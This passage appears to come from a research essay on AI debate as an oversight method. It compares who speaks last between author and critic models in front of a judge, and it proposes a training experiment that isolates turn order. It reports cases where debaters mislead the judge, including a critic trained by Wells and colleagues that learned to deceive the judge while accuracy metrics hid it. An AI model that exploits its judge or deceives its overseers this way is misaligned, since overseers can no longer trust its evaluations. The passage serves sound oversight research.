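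Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training without changing any weights. They generated many solutions, critiques and rebuttals for each problem and selected those the judge scored highest. The turns were sequential, and either the critic or the solution's author spoke last. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone favoured wrong ones, but adding a critique corrected this.

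A rebuttal by the author raised accuracy further on coding problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where the author won more often but was right less often. An author who speaks last can mislead a judge just as a critic can, so changing who speaks last may only change which errors the judge makes. The study covers 28 questions and, like the Gemini study, adds a turn whenever it changes who speaks last.

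Gould and colleagues also found that selecting the most effective critiques helped barely more than using ordinary ones. If that held in training, a designer could leave the critic untrained, so it would never learn to exploit speaking last. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that training against a critic that didn't learn worked no better than having no critic. The results may differ because an author needs many training steps to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, more than selecting among a few dozen samples can imitate.

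*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closest to testing simultaneous turns in this format. After the critic takes a position on the solution, both sides write two rounds of speeches simultaneously. Critiques helped the judge in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges. In those three, removing the simultaneous rounds made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

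Without the speeches, only the critic replies, so this compares a debate in which the critic has the last word with one in which both final turns go unanswered. The result suggests that the choice hardly matters for models that, like these debaters, haven't trained in the format. An untrained critic has had no chance to learn the late attack that Wells and colleagues observed, and the paper explicitly leaves open whether the speeches would be useful in training.

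### A training comparison that would isolate the order

These formats can be combined into an experiment that changes only the order of writing. The author and critic would train in four versions, with the same judge instructions and the same word limits:

| Version | Turns | Final turns that go unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| AB | solution, critique | critic's |
| ABA | solution, critique, rebuttal | author's |
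| ABAB | solution, critique, rebuttal, critic's reply | critic's |
| AB, then both at once | solution, critique, simultaneous closings | both |

The last two versions have the same number of turns and amount of text, and differ only in whether the critic sees the author's closing turn before writing its own. If the author becomes more accurate with simultaneous closings, letting the critic tailor its last turn was doing harm. If the author becomes less accurate, the critic was using that turn to expose real errors.

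Comparing ABA with ABAB would then show whether an author's last word itself helps. ABAB should do at least as well as ABA if the benefit in the Gemini study came from having more text to read, but worse if it came from denying the critic the last word.

The trainer would have to give the first solution the same share of training in every version and run each version several times, since chance differences between runs could easily be as large as the 2 points that separated A from AB. The trainer would also have to record how often the judge rejects correct solutions. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, the author's accuracy kept rising while the critic was learning to deceive the judge, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the deception.
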